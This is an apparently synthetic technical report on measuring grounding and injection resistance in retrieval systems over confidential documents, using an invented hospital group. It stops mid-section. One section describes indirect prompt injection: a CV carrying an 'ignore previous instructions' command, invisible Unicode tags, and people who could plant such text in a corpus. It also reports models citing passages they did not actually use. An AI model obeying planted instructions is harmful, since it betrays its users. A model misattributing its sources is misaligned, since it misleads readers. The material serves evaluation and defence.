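# Measuring grounding and injection resistance in a retrieval system without exporting its documents

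## Retrieval systems, grounding, injected instructions and the confidential corpus

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to a question and adds it to a language model's input. The model then writes an answer from that text, usually with citations. Hospitals, law firms and research groups use RAG because it gives a general-purpose model access to documents outside its training data, and because staff can update the collection without retraining.

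Many retrieval systems draw on confidential documents. The organisation that runs such a system, the operator, still has to find out whether the system's answers are based on the documents and whether text hidden in a document can take control of the model. Measuring either normally requires reading the documents, which most of the people who could do the measuring are not allowed to do.

### One query, from index to citation

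The running example is an invented hospital group. Its corpus consists of 200,000 internal documents: treatment protocols, pharmacy notices, incident reports, equipment manuals, discharge letters and the contents of several shared mailboxes. Staff ask an assistant questions through a browser. A nurse on a day ward asks it how long a patient must stay under observation after a first infusion of an antibody drug.

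Long before she asks, software splits each document in the corpus into passages, short stretches of text that the system stores and retrieves as units. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes an assistant that uses passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), each overlapping the next by 50. At those settings a document of 5,000 tokens yields eleven passages, and if the hospital's documents averaged that length, its index would hold 2.2 million passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

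The retriever embeds the nurse's question with the same model used for the passages and compares the question's vector q with each passage vector p. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), which is closer to 1 the more closely the two vectors align. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores; the healthcare assistant uses k = 5. The generator, a language model, receives the question with those five passages and writes "two hours", adding a marker that points to the infusion protocol. The five passages contain about 2,500 of the corpus's billion tokens. If the protocol is not among them, the assistant should abstain by replying that it cannot answer from the corpus.

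*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run on its closed network since September 2026. It runs on a single server and makes no calls to outside services. Its 7,954 files cover fee schedules, clinical guidelines and hospital manuals, and the connection to patient records is still under construction. The model searches a directory tree by matching strings, without a vector index, then opens what looks useful and searches again if it finds nothing. On 180 questions that the developers wrote, it reached 97.2% accuracy this way, compared with 81.3% when it received the top ten passages from a single search. The gap came from questions that involve filtering or counting.

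Measurement is harder when the model runs its own searches. If the system always retrieves a fixed number of passages, k, an evaluator knows exactly which passages the generator had. When the model chooses what to search for and open, the operator has to log every search and opened file before anyone can check an answer against its sources.

### Grounding and correctness

An answer is grounded if it rests on the retrieved passages, whether or not it is correct. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to commercial legal research tools and scored correctness and grounding separately. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that established the right, is correct and grounded. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police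 questioning, is correct but misgrounded, and a "yes" with no citation is correct but ungrounded.

Magesh and colleagues use "grounding" in a lawyer's sense, so an answer that faithfully follows an inapplicable source counts as misgrounded. Computer scientists usually ask only whether the answer adheres to the text in the model's input. This report uses the narrower sense from here on because it separates faults of the model from faults of the corpus, which different departments in a hospital would repair.

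An answer can be grounded in this sense and still be wrong. Suppose the hospital raised the observation time from one hour to two in March, but nobody removed the old protocol from the index. If the retriever returns the old version, the answer "one hour" is supported by a real passage but puts the patient at risk. Magesh and colleagues found a similar error when they tried a query in a legal research tool. Lexis+ AI cited a real decision that was still good law, but took from it a description of an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

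*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how readily models follow outdated documents. The study collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy, kept the questions each model answered correctly unaided, and then supplied one outdated document. With no instruction to trust the document, Llama lost 30% of its correct answers and Qwen lost 37%. In a stress test on medical questions, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct answers. In a further experiment on 50 of the reversals, changing only the date of the question had a modest effect, but when the old guidance was explicitly said to have stopped applying on a given date, the two largest models gave the current answer almost every time.

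A live retriever may well return the old and new versions together, so these rates don't predict results at a particular hospital. They do show why a grounding score needs a second check that the passages are still in force. Without that check, a faithful answer from a withdrawn protocol counts as a success.

### Support and reliance

Grounding has two parts, support and reliance. A claim is supported if the retrieved or cited passage, read on its own, confirms it. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a public comparison of retrieval systems, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) graded each answer sentence against the passage it cited. A sentence had full support if the passage confirmed everything in it, partial support if the passage confirmed some of it, and no support if the passage confirmed none of it. Sentences without citations automatically counted as unsupported.

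Reliance concerns how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever passage mentions the city, which they call post-rationalisation. If that passage names Berlin as the capital, the output is identical to that of a model that used the passage.

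The difference affects the hospital when its protocol changes from two hours to three, because a generator that took "two hours" from its training data will keep writing "two hours".

To detect the behaviour, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from Command R+'s answers, appended them to other passages, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, and in 57% when the model had classified it as relevant but not cited it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television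 episode. The model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

When the target was an unused retrieved passage, this happened for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. These rates may differ from the 57% partly because of the model, the prompt or the scoring, since Wallat and colleagues counted only reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, and neither result transfers to another system.

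Reliance is hardest to establish where the model could have answered without any documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists relying on the model's memory as a separate error type, "parametric overreliance". In *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that systems without retrieval score below 5% on questions about the emails of the energy company Enron, whereas a model can pass 60% from memory on popular public benchmarks. The gap is partly by design, because they discarded questions that two models could answer without seeing the email. The Hokkaido result still points the same way, since the model there answered 10.7% of the questions correctly without documents. A real hospital corpus mixes material the model can get only from the documents, such as a ward's telephone list, with material it could have learned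 from many other sources, such as the usual handling of a common drug. A correct answer about the drug is therefore weak evidence that the assistant used the documents.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker without direct access to an application can steer it by placing prompts in data it is likely to retrieve. They named this technique indirect prompt injection. An injected instruction is text in a retrieved document, written to make the model do something the user did not ask for. It can work because the model receives the question and the retrieved passages as the same kind of text, and may treat a sentence in a passage as a command.

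*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses. The candidate's CV contains a command to ignore previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. Such a command can be invisible to a human reader. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Generative AI Models* (2024), gives the example of Unicode tags, which are characters that a model processes but a screen does not display.

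An outdated protocol can do as much harm as an injected instruction, but the two require different tests because only the injected instruction is written to steer the model.

In the hospital group, several sorts of people could place an instruction in the corpus:

- Anyone who knows the address of a shared mailbox can send it an email, which the indexing software then picks up.
- A supplier delivers equipment manuals that go into the index unread, and could add a line telling the model to recommend its own infusion pump.
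- Patients and outside clinics send letters that a clerk scans.
- An employee can edit a protocol or upload a file, and knows what colleagues tend to ask, which makes it easier to word a passage that the retriever will rank highly.

Confidentiality offers little protection here. The hospital restricts who may read its documents, while outsiders write some of them every day.

### What counts as export

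The perimeter is the set of machines, networks and people allowed to hold or read the corpus. Corpus content has been exported once anyone outside the perimeter can read or reconstruct it. The obvious way to export it is to copy the files. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) lists indices, embeddings, query logs and generated outputs as other places where sensitive information can leak. Testing adds several more.

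| What leaves | What it carries | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Files, or a copy of the index | The documents themselves | The auditor or hosting company that receives the copy |
| Passages sent to a hosted judge (a model that scores answers) | Source text, word for word | The judge's provider, and anyone with access to its logs |
| Embeddings | Text that an attacker can partly reconstruct | The host of the vector database, or whoever obtains a copy |
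| Test questions written from documents | Facts in the wording, such as the ward where a drug error occurred | Outside annotators, the auditor, the provider of any hosted model that drafts them |
| Answer transcripts | Quoted and paraphrased passages, names, staff queries | The auditor and the readers of its report |
| Detailed scores | Hints of what the corpus does and does not contain | Regulators, customers or the public |

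Operators most often overlook embeddings, because a vector looks like noise. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn vectors back into text. They tested it on clinical notes cut to 32 tokens, into which other researchers had inserted fake names. The model recovered 89% of the full names and reproduced 26% of the notes exactly.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to current commercial embedding models. They recovered 47.4% of 800 health-related prompts exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, from the vectors produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The attacker needs the vectors and must be able to send its own text to the embedding model. The prompts were 60 to 80 characters long and often formulaic, and neither experiment covers passages of 512 tokens, where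 exact recovery is presumably much harder. But a name and a diagnosis fit into 80 characters, so it is prudent to treat vectors as copies of the text.

A hosted embedding model exposes documents more directly, because it needs the text of each passage to compute the vector. The healthcare assistant described earlier uses one from OpenAI for documents such as parking directions and lab test instructions. If the hospital group did the same with its incident reports, they would leave the perimeter before anyone asked a question.

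Writing test questions can also export documents. Ryan and colleagues used between 10 and 50 model calls to produce a single question. They ran openly available models on emails that a US regulator had already published, but with a hosted model and private files, every call that included a document would export it.

Detailed scores carry the least text, and what an outsider can infer from them depends on how finely the operator reports them.

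### An evaluator who may not see the sources

The usual way to measure support conflicts with this list. Thakur and colleagues gave human judges, and GPT-4o through Microsoft's hosted service, 10,907 pairs of an answer sentence and the passage it cited. Passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, so the service received roughly five to eleven million characters of source text. That text came from public web pages, so sending it out was not a problem. The same procedure on the hospital's corpus would send out thousands of confidential passages. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) built an assistant for research groups with unpublished work. To avoid this kind of disclosure, they rejected a hosted judge and used a small one on their own machines.

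Magesh and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem. Thomson Reuters refused them access to one of its products three times and granted it only after they had released their first results. But once they had a tool's answers, they could look up the cited cases, because courts publish their decisions. Nobody outside the hospital can look up its infusion protocol. The remaining options are to bring the judge inside the perimeter, to test on substitute documents, or to run an outsider's tests in an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read.

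Which of these is sufficient depends on who needs convincing. The operator wants to keep the corpus secret, and perhaps any embarrassing result too. It also wants to prove to its board and regulator that the assistant is fit for use on a ward. Because the operator controls both the system and the documents, its own assurance is limited evidence.

An auditor independent of the operator therefore wants proof that the scores come from the system that staff use, running on the real corpus. The auditor also needs to keep the test questions and planted instructions secret from the operator until the test, because the operator could otherwise tune the assistant to pass.

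The model provider, the company that supplies the generator, may want to protect the model's parameters. Whether it is inside the perimeter depends on its contract with the hospital. If the hospital already sends it every query and passage under an agreement that covers patient data, the provider is inside, and test traffic sent on the same terms exports nothing new. A judge supplied by a second company would still be outside the perimeter.

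The patients and staff named in the documents usually take no part in these negotiations. They want their details kept from annotators, auditors and anyone who reads a published transcript. Patients also have the most to lose if the assistant gives the wrong observation time, so they have an interest in someone running the test.

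## Test questions and stand-in document collections

Testing the hospital's assistant requires questions and documents for it to search. The most realistic questions are those that staff have already asked. A language model can write more from the hospital's documents, and the operator can replace personal details in the questions before outsiders see them. If even that is too risky, a tester can use a stand-in corpus, which is a public, synthetic or masked collection that replaces the confidential one. Material further removed from the real corpus is easier to share but provides weaker evidence of how the assistant performs on the ward.

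### Questions that users have asked

Logged questions show what people want to know and how briefly they ask. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The median query had 5.5 words, and queries often just named a topic, such as "human anatomy".

A log of users' questions contains no answer key, so someone who knows the subject has to write one. At the software company Pegasystems, experts selected questions that users had put to two internal assistants and edited the assistants' answers. This produced 94 questions about a product called Launchpad and 99 about sales. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) later used them to check how well generated questions substitute for real ones.

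A new assistant has no log of user questions, but its developers can survey future users about what they would ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, surveyed students at a Warsaw university faculty before launching a chatbot there. They collected 322 questions from 89 respondents, and two people who knew the faculty's website tried to match each question to a page that answered it. They found no single page that answered 157 of the questions (49%). Some of these needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague to match.

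A test set written from documents would omit that 49%, because every question in it would have an answer in those documents. To test whether the assistant abstains when it should, the operator would also need to include questions whose source documents it has withheld from the assistant.

The hospital could survey its ward staff in the same way. Both the log and the survey replies belong inside the perimeter, since a nurse may well type a patient's name into a question.

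### Questions written from the documents

Most teams have too few real questions and ask a language model to write more. The model receives a document and writes a question that the document answers, along with the answer. The team then has an answer key without paying an expert, because it knows which document each question came from. If the documents are confidential, the model has to run inside the perimeter.

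Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether generated questions lead to the same choices as human ones. Two of their four datasets were public and drew on Wikipedia. SQuAD has short factual questions written by crowd workers, and ASQA has deliberately ambiguous questions. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, were proprietary. Each dataset had between 94 and 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each from a sample of 20 documents (50 for Launchpad, whose documents are short).

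One experiment compared four retriever settings with the generator fixed: at most one, five or ten passages above a minimum similarity, and ten passages with no minimum. The other compared five generators with the retriever fixed: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Claude 3 Haiku. The Llama model was no longer available for the Sales set.

They ranked the systems once on the human questions and once on the generated ones, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. If the rankings agree on the order of C pairs of systems and disagree on D pairs, and there are no ties, then

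τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Four settings form only six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers τ to 0.67.

The rankings of retriever settings mostly agreed. When van Elburg and colleagues scored answers with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, the mean τ over the four datasets was 0.84, or about one swapped pair for every two datasets. Two other comparisons with the reference answer, one by shared words and one by meaning, each gave a mean τ of 0.67. The mean τ was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures whether the retriever puts the useful passages at the top.

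The figure is low because there was little difference between the settings' scores on the generated questions. A generated question comes from one document and often reuses its wording, so the top passage was usually enough to answer it, and every setting scored high. On most of the human sets, the one-passage setting did clearly worse because the top passage often didn't contain the answer.

For the generators, the rankings differed substantially, and τ was negative for some combinations of dataset and metric. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that generated questions are simpler and more specific, and that this affects models differently depending on their writing style. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote. The rankings differed even on metrics that use no reference answer, so the questions alone were enough to cause the disagreement.

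These results come from few comparisons, so van Elburg and colleagues ran no significance test. Two unrelated rankings of four settings would reach a τ of 0.67 or more one time in six. They also used one plain prompt and did not filter the questions. The human benchmark may be biased on the proprietary sets, where the reference answers began as an assistant's output, because a generator that writes like that assistant could score well for its style.

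In every comparison, the systems did worse on human questions than on generated ones. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, also found higher scores on generated queries, using a public collection with 51 human and 31 generated queries. The order of the systems changed less than their scores. They also found that GPT-based systems had an advantage on material from GPT-4. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) reported inflated scores too but found no clear evidence of the GPT advantage, so the evidence for that advantage is weaker than the evidence for inflated scores.

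### When the search method changes

Generated questions were not good enough for choosing a retriever for the Warsaw chatbot, although the work of van Elburg and colleagues could suggest that they generally are. Kucia and Gawlik compared three retrievers by Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right page is among the top five results.

| Retriever | 1,851 generated questions | 165 student questions with a source page | Seconds per query |
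|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Vector search (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Vector and keyword search (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

Adding keyword search looks like a clear improvement on the generated questions, but it did not improve results on the students' questions, where the combined retriever took eight times as long as the fastest one for the same score. The keyword method, BM25, scores documents higher when they share words with the question. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, which left many words to match, whereas students wrote questions like "Timetable?".

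The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Van Elburg and colleagues changed how many passages the retriever returns, and more passages generally helped on both kinds of question. Kucia and Gawlik changed how the retriever matches words, which depends directly on how people phrase a question.

The students' questions also clustered on a few pages. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the questions that had a source. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 0.545, the same as the best retriever. Someone would have to know which pages are popular to build that program, but its score shows that hit rate can be a poor measure of retrieval when most people ask about the same few things.

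At the Danish encyclopedia, the error went in the opposite direction. Combining keyword search with vector search raised the share of real queries that returned documents from 62.6% to 72.2%. Hussain and Nielbo also tried a slower method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the retriever searches for text similar to the draft. Compared with the combined retriever, this method raised the share of queries with any result by 32.9 percentage points for generated keyword queries, but by only 14.2 points for real ones.

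The study's headline comparison shows a starker difference. With generated queries, over 90% of searches appeared to need help from a language model, compared with 27.8% in real use. But the two figures seem to use different criteria, so the gains in coverage are the safer comparison. Coverage in this study, however, means only that the search returned something, whether or not it was the right article.

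Generated questions overstated how well keyword search worked in Warsaw and understated it in Denmark, so an operator can't correct for this by subtracting a standard amount from its scores. The operator needs some real questions from its own users.

### Why generated questions sound wrong

A model often writes a question using words that the person asking wouldn't yet know. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who worries about mad cow disease after a friend's trip to Britain. People who read this description searched for the symptoms in humans, while a model produced a query about prion disease and "classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

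Ma and colleagues searched 77,004 queries written by eight models for terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from both the description and the human queries. These made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms. In a sample of 220, human annotators thought that only 45.5% would have required research, so the true rate is probably below 7.4%. An explicit instruction to avoid such terms reduced the share of queries containing one from 33.5% to 20.7%.

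The terms explained less than 2% of the variation in average retrieval scores, so they are unlikely to account for a gap as large as the one in Warsaw. However, most of these queries came from models that were given no documents. The rate rose to 10.2% when Ma and colleagues supplied key terms from the relevant documents, and a model that writes questions from a protocol is given the whole text.

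Real examples help a model write realistic test questions. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) describes a benchmark of searches for scientific papers, in which the model saw human queries before writing its own. Annotators rated the model's queries about as realistic as the human ones, and preferred both to queries that a model had written without examples. The hospital could use a few dozen questions from a staff survey as examples.

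A team that doesn't have real questions yet can use generated ones to find a broken index or to decide how many passages to retrieve. It shouldn't use them to choose a generator or a search method, and it should assume that the absolute score is too high. The model that writes the questions should not be one of the candidates under test.

Some pipelines keep a test question only if the retriever finds the document it came from. This filter removes badly written questions, but it also removes good ones that the retriever fails on.

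Even a small real set is worth the effort. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is too wide to distinguish two similar models, but a set of that size would have exposed the drop in Warsaw from 0.90 to 0.53.

### Questions the model can answer from memory

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measure how much of a test set a model can answer from its training, a problem they call knowledge leakage. They test the model once without any documents and once with exactly the documents that contain the answer, and call the two accuracies A₀ and A₁. A₀ is the leakage, and A₁ − A₀ is the improvement that perfect retrieval could bring. A good test set has a low A₀ and a large A₁ − A₀.

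On three public benchmarks, recent models answered between 31% and 82% of the questions without documents. Liu and colleagues then built a program, SeedRG, to repair such questions. It maps the chain of facts that leads to an answer and replaces each name in the question, answer and documents with an invented one of the same type. For example, it replaces the name of a band with the name of a band that doesn't exist. The program checks that the chain still has the same shape, then asks a model the question three times without documents. If any reply is right, it discards the question and tries new names.

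The results for GPT-5 on one of the benchmarks, HotpotQA, show why leakage matters to someone comparing retrievers:

| GPT-5's accuracy on 74 HotpotQA questions | Original | After SeedRG |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| Correct documents supplied | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| Four retrieval systems, lowest to highest | 83.8–86.5% | 29.7–47.3% |

The four systems score about the same on the original questions but differ by almost 18 points when the questions use invented names, although 74 questions are too few to rank them reliably.

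In the middle row, GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the new questions even when given the correct documents. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' argument that SeedRG preserves difficulty because it keeps the structure of the chain of facts. Some of the fall occurred because the model could no longer fall back on memory, but the replacement may also have made some passages confusing. An operator who rewrites questions this way should also run the test with the correct documents and discard any questions the model still can't answer.

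Ryan and colleagues, who built the question set from Enron emails, measured how good a retriever must be before it helps. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the right document in a varying share of cases and a random one in the rest. On a public set of trivia questions, retrieval helped only if the model received the right document at least about 85% of the time. On the Enron questions, retrieval always helped, and each extra percentage point of successful retrieval added nearly 0.6 points of accuracy.

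The hospital can find leaked questions by running its whole test set with retrieval switched off. It has to change the prompt for this run, because an assistant told to answer only from documents will abstain and appear to know nothing. Asking each question several times reduces the chance of missing an answer the model gives only sometimes.

Suppose the assistant answers 255 of 300 questions correctly (85%), and the same model without the documents answers 90 correctly. The assistant must then have answered at least 165 of the 210 questions the model missed without the documents, or 79%. The 79% is better evidence than the 85% that the assistant uses the documents.

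The 90 questions should stay in the test, with a separate score. Nurses ask about common drugs, and the hospital needs to know whether the answers are right.

### Masked question sets

An outside auditor may want to read the questions, or a hospital may want to share them with other hospitals. Driouich, Cao and Thomas (2025), in *Diverse And Private Synthetic Datasets Generation for RAG evaluation*, propose a pipeline that produces a question set with the personal details replaced. It has three stages:

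1. Software cuts the documents into passages of 256 tokens, computes an embedding of each, and groups similar passages with k-means, a standard clustering method. It then picks representative passages from every group, so that the test covers all topics.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, looks for personal details in the chosen passages and replaces them with substitutes. It also writes a report of what it has replaced.
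3. Another model, GPT-4o, writes questions and answers from the altered passages.

The pipeline masks details before it writes the questions, so the model that writes them never receives the details that the second stage caught. But the first two stages work on the original text, and the published pipeline used models hosted by Azure OpenAI throughout, so running it unchanged would send the hospital's documents out to that provider. An operator whose perimeter does not include Azure OpenAI would have to substitute models on its own machines and measure their accuracy again.

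Driouich and colleagues tested the masking on three public datasets of sentences with labelled personal details. Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.90 for most types of detail. It was 0.91 for surnames, 0.90 for hospital names and mental health information, 0.86 for first names and 0.83 for gender.

Those figures are less reassuring for sentences that hold several details, and the medical sentences contained about four each. If the masking catches each detail with probability p, independently of the others, it catches all four with probability p⁴.

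| Accuracy per detail | Details missed in 1,000 sentences | Sentences with at least one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 48% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 4% |

At the accuracies Driouich and colleagues report, between a third and two thirds of such sentences would still expose something. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because misses may cluster in difficult sentences, leaving more of the others clean, and ordinary hospital prose contains fewer personal details than sentences written to test masking. The study also lists only 422 entities for 1,700 medical sentences, which is consistent with an average of four per sentence only if the total counts distinct entities. Still, a 256-token passage has several sentences, and one surname is enough to identify a patient.

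Catching every name wouldn't be enough to protect identities either, because a phrase like "the drug error on the children's ward in March" identifies the people involved to anyone who works there. Driouich and colleagues do not test against deliberate attempts to recover identities, which they leave for future work.

Masking also affects what the questions can test. If the pipeline changes a patient's name in a question from Larsen to Moreau, the real index contains no record of Moreau, and the assistant should say so. The operator must therefore either run the questions on a masked copy of the documents, which is itself a stand-in corpus, or keep only questions that name no one, such as the one about observation times.

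The clustering in the first stage made the questions more varied, which is also a drawback because the Warsaw students didn't ask varied questions. GPT-4.1 rated a set of 100 at 9.0 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 7.6 for direct prompting. A set that covers all topics evenly is good for finding gaps in the index, but an estimate of how often staff get a right answer should weight each topic by how often it comes up in practice.

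### Synthetic companies and real emails

A stand-in corpus avoids the disclosure problem because it contains no real secrets, or only ones that are already public. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) invented a technology company called Redwood Inference and generated about 500,000 documents for it. More than half are chat messages and almost a quarter are emails. The rest include meeting transcripts, support tickets and shared files.

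The stand-in collection began with a description of a company, its main projects and a staff directory, drafted with a language model and corrected by hand. When writing the core documents, the model could read others from the same project, so that a decision in one could appear in the next. Most documents came from a cheaper process that gave the model less context. The collection also includes deliberate disorder: misfiled documents, off-topic material, and near-copies in which some facts differ.

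The 500 questions fall into ten categories. Most questions have their answer in a single document, but 20 concern documents that contradict each other and 20 have no answer in the corpus. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested handled every unanswerable question correctly, though 20 successes out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

To see how realistic the corpus is, Sun and colleagues compared it with internal documents from their own company, Onyx, and with a collection of web pages. They embedded the documents and calculated three average cosine similarities. The first, local similarity, is the average between each of 1,000 sampled documents and its ten nearest neighbours. For the other two, they divided each corpus into ten clusters and drew 1,000 random pairs of documents from the same cluster and 1,000 from different clusters.

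| Mean cosine similarity | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Onyx | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Within a cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Between clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Difference between the last two | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

When a document's neighbours closely resemble it, the retriever can return many plausible but wrong passages. The synthetic corpus matches the real one in local similarity, so by this measure it is about as hard to search.

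The clusters match less well. Documents on different topics are much less alike at Onyx than at Redwood Inference. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in writing convincing peripheral material, and argue that it matters little because a retriever easily discards such documents. However, they expect company documents to show a wider gap between the last two measures than web pages do. Onyx's gap of 0.20 fits that expectation, but the synthetic corpus's gap of 0.11 is closer to that of the web pages.

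The comparison with Onyx is also favourable because Onyx, like the invented company, makes AI software. A hospital's discharge letters and pharmacy notices could differ from both companies' documents.

The Enron collection has the opposite strengths. It contains emails that people wrote for work, drawn from 150 inboxes. But Ryan and colleagues kept only 103,638 of the original 517,401 emails. They removed near-duplicates, emails under 50 or over 1,000 words, and anything their filters marked as offensive. The hospital's shared mailboxes contain many emails of the kinds they removed, and near-duplicates are a common reason for retrieving the wrong version of a document.

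Each of the 528,304 questions had to be specific enough for a model to pick the right email out of ten similar ones, which encouraged the use of names. Ryan and colleagues think this is why BM25 did so well. It found the right email among its top five results 87.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a neural retriever.

BM25 also beat vector search on EnterpriseRAG-Bench, with 68.8% of answers correct compared with 51.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models have seen too little internal jargon, and the same may be true of hospital jargon. But models wrote the questions in both collections, and the Warsaw result shows how that can favour keyword search. The hospital therefore can't use either benchmark to determine which method would work better for its nurses.

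### Deciding whether a stand-in is close enough

Faults found on a stand-in collection are better evidence of how the assistant will perform on the real documents than successes are. If the assistant attaches citations to the wrong passages in Redwood Inference's documents, it probably does so in the hospital's, because the same software handles both. If it cites Redwood Inference's documents correctly, the hospital knows that the software can work, but not how well it handles scanned letters.

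The effect of a setting, such as the number of passages, may carry over from a stand-in corpus to the real one when the corpora and their questions are similar, but absolute rates do not. An assistant that answers 80% of questions correctly on the stand-in could do much better or worse on the real documents. Sun and colleagues compared the structure of their corpus with that of a real one, but this comparison does not show that systems score alike on both.

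An operator can test the similarity without showing anyone a document. It computes a few summary statistics inside the perimeter and releases only those, and the auditor computes the same ones on the stand-in. Published figures give an idea of how large the differences can be:

| Statistic | Measured values | Measured by | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten nearest documents | 0.83 synthetic, 0.83 real | Sun and colleagues | One corpus has more plausible wrong passages |
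| Similarity between clusters | 0.50 synthetic, 0.36 real | Sun and colleagues | Topics overlap more in one corpus |
| Mean question length | 15.7 words generated, 6.8 real | Kucia and Gawlik | Results for keyword search may not transfer |
| Share of questions that the top three sources answer | 15% generated, 44% real | Kucia and Gawlik | A few documents decide the score in practice |
| Questions without a single source | 0% generated, 49% real | Kucia and Gawlik | The stand-in doesn't test abstention |

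The operator and the auditor have to use the same embedding model, because cosine similarities from different models aren't comparable, and the model has to run on the operator's own machines. They should also use the same passage length and corpus size. Sun and colleagues found that local similarity rises as a corpus grows, so a sample of 5,000 documents would look easier to search than the full collection it came from.

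The operator can estimate how much of the difference would arise by chance. Kucia and Gawlik measured the difference in topic mix between their two question sets on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and got 0.203. They then drew random samples of 165 generated questions and compared each with the full generated set. The difference averaged 0.016, so sampling alone could not have produced the 0.203.

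Similar statistics do not guarantee similar results, so comparing system rankings is a more direct check. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) ranked 27 retrieval systems per language on real queries and again on generated ones, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The hospital could do the same with document collections. It would run several configurations of its assistant on the real documents with real questions, while the auditor runs the same configurations on the stand-in collection. The hospital would then need to release only its ranking of the configurations.

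Two rankings are more likely to agree by chance when they cover few configurations. If two rankings of n configurations are unrelated, τ varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))), which is 0.49 for four configurations, 0.29 for eight and 0.14 for 27. A τ of 0.67 would therefore be weak evidence of agreement with four configurations, but would be unlikely to arise by chance with eight.

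Even a short list of statistics reveals something about the corpus, such as how many incident reports it holds. Formal privacy methods can limit this disclosure. If the statistics don't match the stand-in's, the auditor can look for another stand-in or generate one with the software that Sun and colleagues used to build theirs and have published. The hospital would have to describe its document types and their proportions, but would not have to share the documents.

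## Scoring retrieval and support inside the perimeter

Once the operator has questions and a document collection, it can separately score whether the retriever found the right passages and whether the generator's claims agree with them. A single score for the finished answer would not show whether the retriever or the generator needs repair.

### Recall and the support rate

Recall at k is the share of a question's relevant passages that the retriever returns among its first k results:

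recall@k = (relevant passages in the top k) / (all relevant passages)

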